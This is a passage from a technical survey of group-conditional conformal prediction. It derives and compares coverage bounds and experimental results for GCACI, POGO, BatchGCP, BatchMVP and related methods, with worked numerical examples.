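After a miss, $g_t=-(1-\delta)$ and the threshold was below 1, because it was below a score of at most 1. The change is then at most $2\eta(1-\delta)+\eta^2(1-\delta)^2k$. After a hit, the threshold was at least 0, so the first term lowers the sum or leaves it alone, and the change is at most $\eta^2\delta^2k$. For a target of at least 50%, the first limit is the larger one. Applying it to all $T$ rounds gives

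$$\|\theta_{T+1}\|\le\sqrt{T\big(\eta^2(1-\delta)^2k+2\eta(1-\delta)\big)}.$$

No single parameter can exceed this length, so

$$\left|\text{coverage of }G-(1-\delta)\right|\le\frac{1}{T_G}\sqrt{T\left((1-\delta)^2k+\frac{2(1-\delta)}{\eta}\right)}.$$

For 20,000 rounds, 20 groups, $\eta=1$ and a 90% target, the expression under the root is $20{,}000\times(16.2+1.8)=360{,}000$, so the error is at most 600 hits, or 0.30 for a group with 2,000 rounds. Smaller steps weaken that group's bound to 0.41 at $\eta=0.1$ and 0.99 at $\eta=0.01$.

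The argument applies to every individual run, even when the adversary sees the threshold before choosing the label. ACI also allows this, but MVP does not.

The calculation is pessimistic because it treats every round as a miss. Suppose one of the 20 groups contains everyone, and let $R$ be the length of the final parameter vector. The number of misses then exceeds the intended 2,000 by at most $R$. Each miss adds at most 18 to the squared length and each hit at most 0.2, so

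$$R^2\le18(2{,}000+R)+0.2(18{,}000-R).$$

This gives $R\le208$, and the bound for a group of 2,000 rounds falls from 0.30 to 0.10 with no change to the algorithm.

### The extension to regularised leaders

Gradient descent belongs to a family of algorithms called follow the regularised leader. In each round, such an algorithm minimises the past losses, each replaced by its tangent, plus a penalty $R(\theta)$ that keeps the parameters from reacting too strongly:

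$$\theta_t=\arg\min_\theta\ \sum_{\tau<t}g_\tau\sum_{G:\;x_\tau\in G}\theta_G+R(\theta).$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $\theta_G$ is zero. The derivative of the penalty must therefore cancel the group's summed gradients, which gives

$$\left|\text{coverage of }G-(1-\delta)\right|=\frac{1}{T_G}\left|\frac{\partial R}{\partial\theta_G}(\theta_{T+1})\right|.$$

GCACI is the case $R(\theta)=\|\theta\|^2/(2\eta)$, whose derivative with respect to $\theta_G$ is $\theta_G/\eta$. In their general theorem, Ramalingam and colleagues state this relation as an upper bound, using the largest derivative over all groups.

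This theorem converts a limit on the derivative into a limit on the coverage error, but a separate proof is needed that the derivative stays small. It can grow under the penalty $\sum_G(\theta_G\ln\theta_G-\theta_G)$, which keeps all parameters positive and leads to multiplicative updates. If every score is 0, coverage stays at 100% however long the game lasts. The parameters then shrink towards 0, and the derivative $\ln\theta_G$ grows in magnitude in proportion to the number of rounds. Ramalingam and colleagues prove only for gradient descent that the derivative stays small.

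### Is the square root necessary?

The proof also works for partial membership, where an example belongs to $G$ with a weight between 0 and 1. This weight multiplies the parameter in the threshold and the step in the update, and $T_G$ becomes the group's total weight. For such groups, parameter growth of order $\sqrt T$ is unavoidable.

The counterexample uses one group, a step of 1 and a score of 1 in every round. The weight is 0 in round 1 and $1/(2\sqrt{t-1})$ afterwards. Every miss raises the parameter, but the shrinking weight keeps the threshold below 1, so every round is a miss. With a 90% target, the parameter is about 127 after 20,000 rounds. The group's total weight is then only about 141, or roughly $\sqrt T$, and its coverage error is the full 0.9. In a more ordinary case, $T/2$ rounds with full weight come first. The total weight is then at least $T/2$, and the error is still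 of order $\sqrt T/T_G$.

Ramalingam and colleagues conjecture that the parameters grow much more slowly for binary groups, where each example is either in a group or not, and perhaps do not grow with $T$ at all. They could not prove this. In 2026, Bharti and colleagues still list only the $\sqrt T$ bound for GCACI.

However, a bound without $T$ follows from an older result about the perceptron, an early learning algorithm for classification. *A Robust Perceptron Cycling Theorem and Applications* (Harks, 2026) restates Block and Levin's result. The result concerns a point that moves by steps from a fixed finite set, where some weighted average of the steps in the set is zero. If each step has an inner product of at most zero with the current position, the point always stays within a fixed distance of its start. Neither Harks nor Ramalingam and colleagues apply this theorem to GCACI, but the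 derivation is short.

Let $z=\theta/\eta$ be the position, and let $c_t$ be the vector with a 1 for each group that contains the example and a 0 for the others.

1. A hit moves $z$ by $-\delta c_t$. The threshold was at least 0, so the inner product of this step with $z$ is at most zero, as the theorem requires.
2. A miss moves $z$ by $(1-\delta)c_t$. Here the inner product can be positive, because the threshold may have been anywhere below 1, but it is less than $(1-\delta)/\eta$.
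3. To absorb this excess, add one coordinate to $z$ and start it at $a=\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\eta}$. Split each miss into two steps. The first moves $z$ as before and lowers the new coordinate from $a$ to 0, which subtracts $a^2=(1-\delta)/\eta$ from the inner product. The second raises the coordinate back to $a$ and has an inner product of zero.

With $k$ binary groups there are at most $2^k$ membership vectors, so only finitely many steps are possible. For each membership vector, the steps average to zero when weighted in the proportion $\delta$ for the first part of a miss, $\delta$ for the second part and $1-\delta$ for a hit. The theorem then bounds $|\theta_G|/\eta$ by a constant that depends on $k$, $\delta$ and $\eta$, but not on $T$ or the data. A group's coverage error therefore falls like $1/T_G$. The theorem does not apply to the counterexample because the weights there keep taking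 new values.

If this derivation is right, it establishes how the bound depends on $T$ but not how it depends on $k$. The theorem doesn't give a usable constant, and the constant might be extremely large for 20 groups. At 20,000 rounds, the explicit $\sqrt T$ bound is still the one to use.

### The experiments against MVP

Ramalingam and colleagues compared GCACI with MVP on three datasets that Bastani and colleagues used, with a target coverage of 90% and a step size of 1.

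- The first task is the AMD volatility forecast over 5,283 trading days, with the same 20 overlapping groups of days and the same added noise as before.
- The second uses 1,503 measurements of NASA airfoils, where a linear regression trained on a quarter of the data predicts the sound level. The sequence starts with another quarter of the data. The remaining half follows, resampled so that some feature values become much more common than in training. Six groups contain every round, every second round and so on up to every sixth.
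- The third uses American census records from the Folktables collection to predict the incomes of 52,794 people. All the Californians come first and then the Pennsylvanians, although the model was trained in California only. There are nine racial groups, two sexes and a group for everyone, so each person belongs to three groups.

GCACI's coverage approached 90% much faster than MVP's in all three tasks. MVP did not fully converge on some of the smaller groups. The census task included four very small racial groups that Bastani and colleagues had left out, and GCACI converged quickly on those too.

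The largest parameter stayed below a small constant throughout each run, so the observed coverage error fell roughly like $1/T_G$. The conjecture predicts this behaviour, though three datasets can't test the worst case. Ramalingam and colleagues also varied the step and recorded how long each group took to come within one percentage point of the target and stay there. Larger steps were generally faster, and a step of 1 was usually the fastest.

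### Coverage from sets that are too wide and too narrow

These comparisons measure coverage, not the size of the prediction sets. A step size of 1 is very large when scores lie between 0 and 1. In the census task, a miss raises three parameters by 0.9 each, so the next person with the same memberships gets a threshold 2.7 higher.

Suppose all examples belong to the same three groups and the scores are uniform between 0 and 0.2. A constant threshold of 0.18 would cover 90% of them. GCACI with a step of 1 instead repeats this cycle of ten rounds:

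| Rounds of the cycle | Thresholds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | miss |
| 2 to 7 | 2.7, 2.4, 2.1, 1.8, 1.5, 1.2 | hits, with every label in the set |
| 8 to 10 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | hits, with sets larger than necessary |

Each group's coverage is exactly 90%. If full sets count as thresholds of 1, the average threshold is 0.78, more than four times the 0.18 that was enough. No individual set has a 90% chance of containing the label, because each threshold in the cycle either always covers it or never does.

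GCACI's guarantee does not rule this out, even with data this simple. A small step avoids it here. With $\eta=0.01$, a miss raises the threshold by 0.027 and a hit lowers it by 0.003, so the threshold settles near 0.18. On other data, even a small step does not prevent the problem, because the adversary can still force misses at some thresholds and hits at others. There is also no single step that is best for both guarantees, because regret bounds for gradient descent are best with a step of about $1/\sqrt T$ and uninformative with a constant step, whereas the coverage bound is best with a large step.

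Adding MVP's buckets to the list of groups would not help, because the learner has to know which groups contain the example before it can add up their parameters, and the bucket depends on the resulting threshold. Ramalingam and colleagues exclude such groups for this reason. GCACI's faster convergence is therefore a reason to prefer it when only group coverage is required, but it does not show that GCACI is a better way to get multivalid coverage.

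### Gradient equilibrium

At about the same time, Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025), in *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning*, derived the group-coverage result independently as part of a theory that applies to many losses. A sequence of parameters is in gradient equilibrium if the average of the losses' gradients, each taken at the parameter in use that round, tends to zero:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\ell_t(\theta_t)\to0.$$

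The meaning of the condition depends on the loss. For the squared error of a constant prediction, it means that predictions are right on average. For the pinball loss, it means marginal coverage at the target rate. When the pinball loss is applied to GCACI's sum of parameters, each component of the gradient corresponds to one group, so the condition means group coverage.

Summing the updates works for any such loss, so gradient descent with a constant step size reaches equilibrium whenever the parameters stay bounded or grow more slowly than $T$. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the theory to step sizes that change over time and to mirror descent, which can replace the Euclidean distance between parameters with other measures.

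As with coverage, neither this condition nor low regret implies the other. In one simulation, Angelopoulos and colleagues used gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 to predict independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The average prediction error went to zero, but the average regret did not, because the prediction kept moving around the mean. The GCACI cycle in the table moves around the right threshold in the same way.

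The theory can also be used to adjust predictions so that they are unbiased within groups, rather than to produce prediction sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it to correct forecasts of how long patients stay in a Boston hospital. The average error is guaranteed to tend to zero for each ethnicity and each marital status. In this case too, a user would have to check separately that the corrections don't fluctuate too widely.

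### Dividing by the number of groups

Overlap makes GCACI's threshold jump further. Two examples that share five groups affect each other five times as strongly as two that share one. Lyu and Cheung (2026), in *Normalization is Enough*, replace the sum of the parameters with their average, so that the threshold is

$$q_t=\frac{1}{k_t}\sum_{G:\;x_t\in G}\theta_{t,G}.$$

Each parameter still takes a full step, so the identity between coverage and the final parameter still holds. In the three-group example, a miss now raises the threshold by 0.9 instead of 2.7.

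In experiments on a regression problem that changes over time, Lyu and Cheung report coverage closer to the target and much smaller prediction sets than with existing methods. When they changed the method's components one at a time, the gain came from the normalisation rather than from smaller steps or a penalty on the parameters. They also use the method to filter the documents that a search system passes to a language model. The filter passes on far fewer documents but keeps most of the relevant ones.

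The theoretical gain is harder to use. As Bharti and colleagues give it, the coverage bound is the smaller of two expressions:

$$\frac{1}{T_G}\min\left\{\sqrt{Tk\left((1-\delta)^2+\frac{2(1-\delta)}{\eta}\right)},\ \frac{2^{k+1}(1+\eta)}{\eta}\right\}.$$

The second expression doesn't grow with $T$, but for 20 groups and $\eta=1$ it allows an error of about 4.2 million hits. Bharti and colleagues calculate that with 25 groups it improves on GCACI's bound only after some 45 trillion rounds. Until then the first expression applies, and it is looser than GCACI's because a miss now implies only that the average parameter was below 1, so the sum may have been as high as $k$. With 20 groups and 2,000 rounds in the group, the bound is 0.51 instead of 0.30. The reason to normalise is therefore the smaller sets.

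### POGO: one betting game per group

Both versions of GCACI require a step size, and the right value depends on data the user hasn't seen. Bharti and colleagues developed POGO (Portfolios for Online Group Conformal), which needs no step size. It extends a method for marginal coverage by Liu, Dobriban and Orabona in which the learner bets imaginary money on the next coverage error.

POGO plays one such game for each group. Every game starts with a wealth of $W_G=1/k$. For binary groups, a round has five steps:

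1. For each group, estimate the miss rate from its record so far:
$$\lambda_G=\frac{\text{misses in }G+\tfrac12}{\text{rounds in }G+1}.$$
2. Turn the difference from the intended miss rate into a bet, as a multiple of current wealth:
$$\beta_G=\frac{\lambda_G-\delta}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$
3. Set the group's parameter to $\theta_G=\beta_GW_G$.
4. Add up the parameters of the groups that contain the example to get the threshold.
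5. When the score arrives, multiply the wealth of each of these groups by $1-\beta_Gg_t$.

The last factor simplifies to $\lambda_G/\delta$ after a miss and $(1-\lambda_G)/(1-\delta)$ after a hit. When a group has had too many misses, the method bets on more of them, and if they occur, the group's wealth and threshold grow multiplicatively. The threshold can therefore rise quickly after the data change, without large steps when the data are steady.

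A single group with a 90% target and 34 hits in 40 rounds has an estimated miss rate of $6.5/41=0.159$. Its wealth after these rounds is 0.204 and its bet is 0.65 times that, so the threshold is 0.13. In the next round, a miss would raise the wealth to 0.323 and the threshold to 0.28, while a hit would lower them to 0.190 and 0.12.

### Why the wealth limits the coverage error

The proof compares an upper and a lower bound on total wealth. The upper bound comes from the games' combined gain in round $t$, which is $-g_tq_t$. This gain is at most zero after a hit, and after a miss it is $(1-\delta)q_t$, which is less than $(1-\delta)s_t$. Since scores are at most 1, total wealth after $T$ rounds is at most $1+(1-\delta)T$, or about 18,000 after 20,000 rounds with $\delta=0.1$.

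The lower limit comes from the betting rule, a case of Cover's universal portfolio. This is an investment strategy whose final wealth is never far below that of the best constant bet in hindsight. Here the factor is at most $\sqrt{\pi(T+1)}$. If a group has a coverage error of $V_G$ hits, the best constant bet would have multiplied its wealth by at least

$$\exp\left(\frac{V_G^2}{2T_G\delta(1-\delta)+\tfrac23|V_G|}\right).$$

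A large coverage error would thus have pushed the group's wealth above the upper limit. The argument resembles the one for MVP, with wealth in place of the potential.

Write $U$ for the logarithm of the upper limit, corrected for the universal portfolio's factor and the starting wealth:

$$U=\ln\big(1+(1-\delta)(T+1)\big)+\tfrac12\ln\big(\pi(T+1)\big)+\ln k.$$

The theorem then states that

$$\left|\text{coverage of }G-(1-\delta)\right|\le\frac{U+\sqrt{2T_G\delta(1-\delta)U}}{T_G}.$$

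The full version also covers unbounded scores, provided they grow no faster than a fixed power of $t$. Only the first logarithm in $U$ changes. For partial membership, the learner must compute an integral for each group in each round, and the total work grows like $kT^2$. The formula in step 1 avoids this for binary groups.

### The guarantees in numbers

For 20,000 rounds, 20 groups and a 90% target, $U$ is $9.80+5.52+3.00=18.3$. The bound for a group with 2,000 rounds is then $(18.3+81.2)/2{,}000=0.050$. Skipping the last simplification in the proof would lower it to 0.044. The table compares the methods for scores between 0 and 1, and values above 0.9 are uninformative. It also includes GCACI with steps that decay like $t^{-0.1}$, using a formula from Bharti and colleagues that leaves out constants.

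| Method | 20 groups, $T_G=2{,}000$ | 20 groups, $T_G=200$ | 1,000 groups, $T_G=2{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCACI, $\eta=1$ | 0.30 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| GCACI, decaying step | 0.47 | 4.7 | 2.4 |
| Normalised GCACI, $\eta=1$ | 0.51 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| POGO | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

POGO has the advantage because its bound depends on the number of groups through a logarithm instead of a square root, and because the main term depends on the group's own rounds, $T_G$, instead of all $T$ rounds. Bharti and colleagues note that POGO's bound goes to zero for groups whose size grows faster than $\ln T$, whereas GCACI's does so only for groups that grow faster than $\sqrt T$.

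Part of the sixfold difference in the first column comes from the proofs, not the algorithms. Counting hits and misses separately reduced GCACI's figure to 0.10. For very long sequences, GCACI has the smaller bound, because the perceptron argument gives it an error of order $1/T_G$ on binary groups, while POGO's bound falls only as $\sqrt{\ln T/T}$ for a group with a fixed share of the rounds.

### POGO in experiments

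Bharti and colleagues compared POGO with the three forms of GCACI but not with MVP, reasoning that GCACI had already beaten MVP. In the main simulation, 50 groups overlap at random over 50,000 rounds. Two of the groups contain only 5% of the examples each, and their scores drift. They ran each method 50 times for coverage targets from 90% to 99% and recorded the coverage of the worst group, the average interval radius and the longest run of consecutive misses in any group.

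With scores between 0 and 1, all methods except one variant kept every group's coverage within three points of the target. POGO had the smallest average radius at every coverage level, and its longest run of misses was at most two misses longer than the best method's. In a second simulation, the scores of one rare group jumped by 0.6 a third of the way through. GCACI with a step of 0.01, which had done well before, had much longer runs of misses. POGO's runs stayed short, and it again had the best combination of coverage and radius. When one group's scores grew quadratically, POGO's intervals were half as wide as those of the best GCACI variant.

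The results on real data are less favourable. One task predicts the length of about 26,000 stays in intensive care, with groups by race, insurance and sex. Another predicts the opening prices of shares such as Nvidia and Meta, with groups by calendar date and market conditions. POGO's intervals were slightly narrower than GCACI's, but its coverage was one to two percentage points below target. Some of the difference in width is therefore due to lower coverage. The targets ranged from 95% to 99%, and at 99% a shortfall of one point doubles the number of misses. The hospital data are also not in reliable time order, so that task tests group coverage more than adaptation to change.

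This kind of shortfall follows from POGO's design. Its threshold depends only on the record, and a group with perfect coverage has a parameter close to 0. With one group and a 90% target, holding a threshold of 0.5 requires about 43 surplus misses after 2,000 rounds (2.1 percentage points) and about 160 after 20,000 rounds (0.8 points). GCACI requires $0.5/\eta$ surplus misses regardless of the length of the run, which is half a miss with a step size $\eta$ of 1 and 50 misses with a step size of 0.01. On steady data, GCACI can therefore have much more accurate coverage than POGO despite its weaker bound at this scale. With a step size of 1, however, it may reach that coverage by alternating between full and nearly empty sets.

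## The batch algorithms for exchangeable data

GCACI and POGO learn from every new label, but in many applications no labels arrive once the predictor is in use. For example, someone who estimates incomes from census answers may know the true incomes from one past survey but never learn those of the people the estimates are for. *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, by Jung and colleagues, treats this case. The learner uses a calibration sample of $n$ labelled examples once, to choose a fixed threshold function $q(x)$. The prediction set for a new example then contains every label whose score is at most $q(x)$. Split conformal prediction is the special case in which $q$ is constant.

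The theorems assume that the calibration examples and all later ones are drawn independently from one distribution. They also hold for infinite exchangeable sequences, because by de Finetti's theorem any such sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. This argument doesn't cover draws without replacement from a finite urn.

An online method can be turned into a batch one. Gupta and colleagues run their algorithm through the calibration sample, save its state after each example, and then pick a saved state at random for each new example. Jung and colleagues consider this generally impractical and give two direct algorithms, which produce deterministic threshold functions. BatchGCP gives the target coverage in each group, and BatchMVP gives multivalid coverage.

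### One convex problem for group coverage

BatchGCP (batch group-conditional predictor) uses one parameter per group and adds them up, as GCACI does:

$$q_\theta(x)=q_0(x)+\sum_{G:\;x\in G}\theta_G.$$

The starting function $q_0$ can be any earlier guess at the thresholds, or zero. The learner chooses the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the expected pinball loss $\mathbb{E}[\ell(q_\theta(x),s)]$, or in practice the average loss over the calibration sample. The problem is convex and has one variable per group, so standard solvers can handle it.

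Group coverage follows from the slope of this loss. Raising $\theta_G$ raises the threshold of every member of $G$ by the same amount and leaves all other thresholds alone. The slope of the pinball loss in the threshold is the coverage (1 or 0) minus the target, so

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_G}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(q_\theta(x),s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}[x\in G]\big(\mathbf{1}[s\le q_\theta(x)]-(1-\delta)\big)\Big]=\Pr[x\in G]\,\big(\text{coverage of }G-(1-\delta)\big).$$

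At the minimum, all these slopes are zero. If the scores have a continuous distribution, each group therefore has coverage of exactly $1-\delta$, regardless of how the groups overlap.

On a finite sample the loss has kinks, and the fitted function usually passes exactly through some of the scores. With continuous scores, it passes through at most as many as there are groups. Each of these scores can change a group's count of covered examples by at most one. With 20 groups, the coverage of a group of 7,500 calibration examples is therefore at most 0.27 percentage points above the target within the sample.

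### Two overlapping groups

Suppose a third of the examples belong only to group A, a third only to group B, and a third to both. Their scores are uniform from 0 up to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. With a 90% target and $q_0=0$, the conditions for the two groups are

$$\frac12\left(\frac{\theta_A}{0.2}+\frac{\theta_A+\theta_B}{0.8}\right)=0.9,\qquad \frac12\left(\frac{\theta_B}{0.5}+\frac{\theta_A+\theta_B}{0.8}\right)=0.9.$$

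The solution is $\theta_A=0.192$ and $\theta_B=0.48$.

| Membership | Range of scores | Threshold | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0 to 0.2 | 0.192 | 96% |
| B only | 0 to 0.5 | 0.480 | 96% |
| Both | 0 to 0.8 | 0.672 | 84% |

Coverage in each group is the average of 96% and 84%, which is 90%. The method of Barber and colleagues gives each example the largest threshold among its groups. Ignoring its small correction to the target, it also reaches 90% coverage in both groups here. But each group needs a threshold of 0.64 on its own, so every example gets 0.64, while BatchGCP's average threshold is 0.448.

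Overall coverage under BatchGCP is 92%, not 90%, because the user didn't name the whole population as a group. Adding that group gives a third parameter, and the solution becomes $-0.09$ for everyone, $0.27$ for A and $0.54$ for B. The thresholds are then 0.18, 0.45 and 0.72, and coverage is 90% in all three rows. Three parameters can fit three kinds of member exactly. With many overlapping groups, there are far more combinations of memberships than parameters, so coverage within a combination can still differ from 90%.

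### Correcting one group and threshold at a time

In the table, every set with a threshold of 0.672 comes with 84% coverage, so the thresholds are not calibrated. BatchMVP (batch multivalid predictor) repairs errors of this kind. It restricts the thresholds to the grid $0,\tfrac1m,\dots,1$. Write $P_{G,v}$ for the probability that an example belongs to $G$ and has threshold $v$, and $e_{G,v}$ for the coverage error on those examples. The algorithm's goal is

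$$\sum_v P_{G,v}\,e_{G,v}^2\le a\quad\text{for every group }G,$$

where $a$ is a tolerance that the user chooses. Each term of the sum is then at most $a$, so

$$|e_{G,v}|\le\sqrt{a/P_{G,v}}.$$

With $a=0.0001$, coverage may be off by up to 3.2 percentage points where a group and threshold together account for 10% of the population, and by up to 10 points where they account for 1%. As in the online definition, the allowed error is proportional to one over the square root of the pair's size. BatchMVP uses exact grid values where MVP uses buckets, so errors at neighbouring thresholds can't offset each other.

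The loop starts from any threshold function, rounded to the grid:

1. Compute the sum above for every group. If none exceeds $a$, stop.
2. Find the group $G$ and the threshold value $v$ with the largest $P_{G,v}\,e_{G,v}^2$.
3. Find the shift, in grid steps, that brings coverage on these examples closest to $1-\delta$.
4. Add this shift to the threshold of every member of $G$ whose threshold is $v$, and go back to step 1.

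The starting point is BatchGCP's solution with two parameters, with $m=100$ and $a=0.0001$. Rounding gives thresholds of 0.19, 0.48 and 0.67. The largest weighted error is at 0.67, where coverage is 83.75%.

| Pass | Examples | Shift | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | 0.67 to 0.72 | 83.75% | 90% |
| 2 | B only | 0.48 to 0.45 | 96% | 90% |
| 3 | A only | 0.19 to 0.18 | 95% | 90% |

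Two of the three shifts are negative. Taken literally, the pseudocode of Jung and colleagues rules these out because it takes the shift from values between 0 and 1, so an implementation has to allow negative shifts too.

The final predictor is the starting function plus the list of shifts. For a new example, the shifts are considered in order, and each one applies only if the example belongs to that shift's group and its current threshold is the one that shift adjusts.

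### Why the loop ends

The example is easy because no shift disturbs an earlier one. In general, shifting the members of one group also moves people in other groups, possibly to a value that other examples already have, so a correction can create a new error elsewhere. This can't continue forever, because every pass lowers the pinball loss, which can't fall below zero.

Assume that an interval of length $h$ never contains more than a share $\lambda h$ of the scores, for any $x$. If the loop hasn't stopped, some group's sum exceeds $a$. The sum has $m+1$ terms, so the largest is at least $a/(m+1)$, which is at least $a/(2m)$. By the triangle argument that links regret to coverage, a shift to exactly the right coverage would lower the loss by at least

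$$\frac{P_{G,v}\,e_{G,v}^2}{2\lambda}\ge\frac{a}{4\lambda m}.$$

The shift has to be a whole number of grid steps, so it may miss the ideal value by up to $1/m$. That adds at most $\lambda/m^2$ to the loss. With $m=8\lambda^2/a$, the net reduction per pass is

$$\frac{a^2}{32\lambda^3}-\frac{a^2}{64\lambda^3}=\frac{a^2}{64\lambda^3}.$$

The loss starts at no more than 1, so there are at most $64\lambda^3/a^2$ passes. (The printed theorem has 32 instead of 64, but the steps of its proof give 64.) Adding groups makes each pass slower but doesn't change this limit.

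For $a=0.001$ and $\lambda=1$, the limit is 64 million passes, on a grid of 8,000 steps. In the experiments below, the loop took about ten passes on census data and about 45 on synthetic data.

### From the sample to the population

The argument so far assumes that the distribution is known. With only a finite sample, the loop could fit its shifts to chance patterns in the data. Jung and colleagues limit this risk by counting the possible outputs. Each pass chooses a group, a threshold value and a shift, so after $T$ passes there are at most $\big((m+1)^2|\mathcal{G}|\big)^T$ possible functions. A bound that holds for all of them at once also holds for the one the loop returns. Earlier analyses of multicalibration for means used a fresh sample for each pass or added noise to every measurement. The counting argument lets the learner reuse one sample for every pass, as a practical user would.

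If the loop stops after $T$ passes on the sample, the tolerance on the population exceeds $a$ by a term of order

$$\lambda\sqrt{\frac{T\log(\lambda|\mathcal{G}|/a)}{a\,n}}$$

plus a term that shrinks like $1/n$. A fast stop therefore improves the guarantee, although not enough to make it informative at ordinary sample sizes. With 46 passes, 100 grid steps, 20 groups and 15,000 examples, the excess is well over 50, for a quantity that can't be larger than 0.81 at a 90% target.

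A further theorem gives the sample size $n$ needed for the loop to stop in time on the sample. For 20 groups, $\lambda=1$ and $a=0.01$, the printed formula requires about $9\times10^{18}$ examples. That tolerance of 0.01 still allows errors of ten percentage points, even on a threshold that applies to everyone. The proof also mistakenly sets $m=\lambda^2/(2a)$, which makes its upper bound on the change in loss positive. The step needs $m$ above $\lambda^2/a$, and a larger grid appears to repair it but changes the constants.

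BatchGCP's guarantee is simpler but also loose. The fitted parameters' loss exceeds the minimum by an amount of order $n^{-1/2}$. If a group had coverage error $e$, the loss could be reduced by at least $\Pr[x\in G]\,e^2/(2\lambda)$, so the bound on $e$ is of order $n^{-1/4}$. For 20 groups and 15,000 calibration examples, the printed bound for a group with half the population is 1.9 even with favourable constants, and it reaches 0.05 only at about 78 billion examples.

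### Synthetic and census experiments

Jung and colleagues tested both algorithms at a 90% coverage target against ordinary split conformal prediction, which uses one threshold, and the largest-threshold method of Barber and colleagues. All four methods used the absolute residual as the score.

The synthetic task is a linear regression with ten binary and 90 continuous features. Each binary feature defines two groups, one for each value, which makes 20 overlapping groups. The variance of the label noise rises by 1 if the first binary feature is 1, by 2 if the second is, and so on up to 10. Each of the 50 runs used 5,000 examples to train the regression, 15,000 to calibrate the thresholds and 20,000 to test them.

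BatchGCP's coverage was almost exactly 90% in every group, and BatchMVP's was within about one percentage point of that. Split conformal prediction undercovered the noisy groups and overcovered the quiet ones. The largest-threshold method overcovered nearly every group, the quiet ones most of all.

More surprisingly, BatchGCP did almost as well as BatchMVP on calibration error at each threshold, for which it has no guarantee. The design of the task probably helped, because the noise variance is a sum of contributions from the binary features, so a threshold that adds up group parameters can come close to the right value for every combination of features. The two-group example shows that such a threshold doesn't always come close.

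In the second task, a model predicts people's incomes from 2018 census survey records, and the seven groups are five racial groups and two sexes. Jung and colleagues ran the experiment separately in the ten largest American states, using 60% of each state's data for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing, over 50 random splits. In California, both algorithms had coverage very close to 90% in every group. BatchGCP's group coverage was slightly more accurate, while BatchMVP had lower calibration error. The largest-threshold method substantially overcovered two of the groups and generally produced larger prediction sets. BatchMVP stopped after an average of 10.6 passes in California and between 9.7 and 13.2 in the other states. Both algorithms calibrated tens of thousands of examples in a few seconds.

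A third experiment works directly on scores, without a model. Its examples are whole numbers below 5,000, group $j$ consists of the multiples of $j$ for $j$ up to 15, and the noise grows with the number of groups a number belongs to. Both methods had calibration errors on the order of 0.001. These are averages of squared errors, so the typical coverage error is about three percentage points. BatchMVP's group coverage varied less from run to run.

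These results are good evidence that both algorithms cover overlapping groups accurately when calibration data are plentiful. They are weaker evidence for preferring BatchMVP, since BatchGCP was often nearly as well calibrated. Every test set came from the same distribution as its calibration sample, so the experiments don't show how either algorithm performs when the distribution changes.

### Adding the new example to the regression

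BatchGCP fits its parameters to only the calibration examples and then applies them to a new example. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, include the new example in the fit. For each possible score $S$ of the new example, they run the same quantile regression on all $n+1$ examples, with $S$ as the score of the last one. A label belongs to the prediction set if its score is at most the threshold from the regression that includes that score.

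When $S$ is the true score, the regression treats all $n+1$ examples alike. Its first-order condition makes coverage within each group correct over these examples, apart from those that lie exactly on the fitted function. By exchangeability the new example is equally likely to be any of them. The result for continuous scores is

$$1-\delta\ \le\ \Pr[s\le q(x)\mid x\in G]\ \le\ 1-\delta+\frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{(n+1)\Pr[x\in G]}.$$

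The lower bound requires no condition on density, so it also holds for discrete scores. With 20 groups and 15,000 calibration examples, coverage in a group containing half the population exceeds $1-\delta$ by at most 0.27 percentage points. A randomised version gives coverage of exactly $1-\delta$ in every group.

These figures aren't directly comparable to BatchGCP's bound of 1.9, because the probability means something different. In the guarantee of Gibbs and colleagues, it averages over the draw of the calibration sample as well as the new example. But a hospital that calibrates once has coverage that depends on the one sample it drew. If a group's threshold depends on 100 calibration examples of its own, coverage varies between samples with a standard deviation of about three points, so many hospitals would have 87% or 93% coverage even though the average is right. BatchGCP's theorem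 limits the error for all but a small share of calibration samples, which is more useful to a single user, but its bound is far weaker.

Gibbs and colleagues therefore also compared the methods by simulation, using a linear model with groups defined by the sign of each feature. Coverage from plain quantile regression, as in BatchGCP, fell noticeably short of 90% when the number of features was 5% or 10% of the number of calibration examples. Their own method's coverage stayed close to 90% from one calibration sample to the next, though they have no theorem guaranteeing this. This is consistent with the accurate coverage in the experiments above, which used 20 groups and 15,000 examples, a ratio of about 0.1%. With 20 groups and only 200 examples, the ratio would be 10%, which is in the range where plain regression fell short.

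BatchGCP solves one problem, after which a prediction requires adding a few numbers. The method of Gibbs and colleagues needs a new regression for each new example and, taken literally, a fit for every real number $S$. They show that whether a score qualifies changes only once as $S$ rises, so the algorithm only has to find the cut-off. It fits one regression to the calibration sample, then updates that fit for each new example with standard linear programming tools. This is much faster than a full fit per example, but the system has to keep the calibration data and solve a small problem at every prediction.

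The method can also use any linear family of functions of the features in place of the group indicators. This gives correct average coverage when the population is reweighted by any nonnegative function in the family. In a test on crime rates in American communities, with 650 calibration examples and 200 random splits, Gibbs and colleagues reweighted the communities by their shares of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian residents. Their prediction sets had the intended 90% coverage under each weighting, while split conformal prediction had it only for the unweighted average. Exact coverage is impossible for richer families, such as smooth functions of all the features, so Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty to the regression and estimate how much it reduces coverage under each weighting.

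### Newer bounds and more flexible sets

Later theory has narrowed the gap between BatchGCP's weak guarantee and its good results. *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that with high probability over the calibration sample, plain quantile regression undercovers no group by more than order

$$\frac{1}{\Pr[x\in G]}\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{n}\log\frac{n}{|\mathcal{G}|}}.$$

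The error now falls as $n^{-1/2}$. With the bound's constants and 95% confidence, about eight million examples are enough for a five-point bound in the case that previously took 78 billion. That is still far more than the experiments used. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) has a two-sided bound of the same order in $n$. It also lets group membership depend on the label as well as the features, which the threshold functions of BatchGCP and BatchMVP don't allow.

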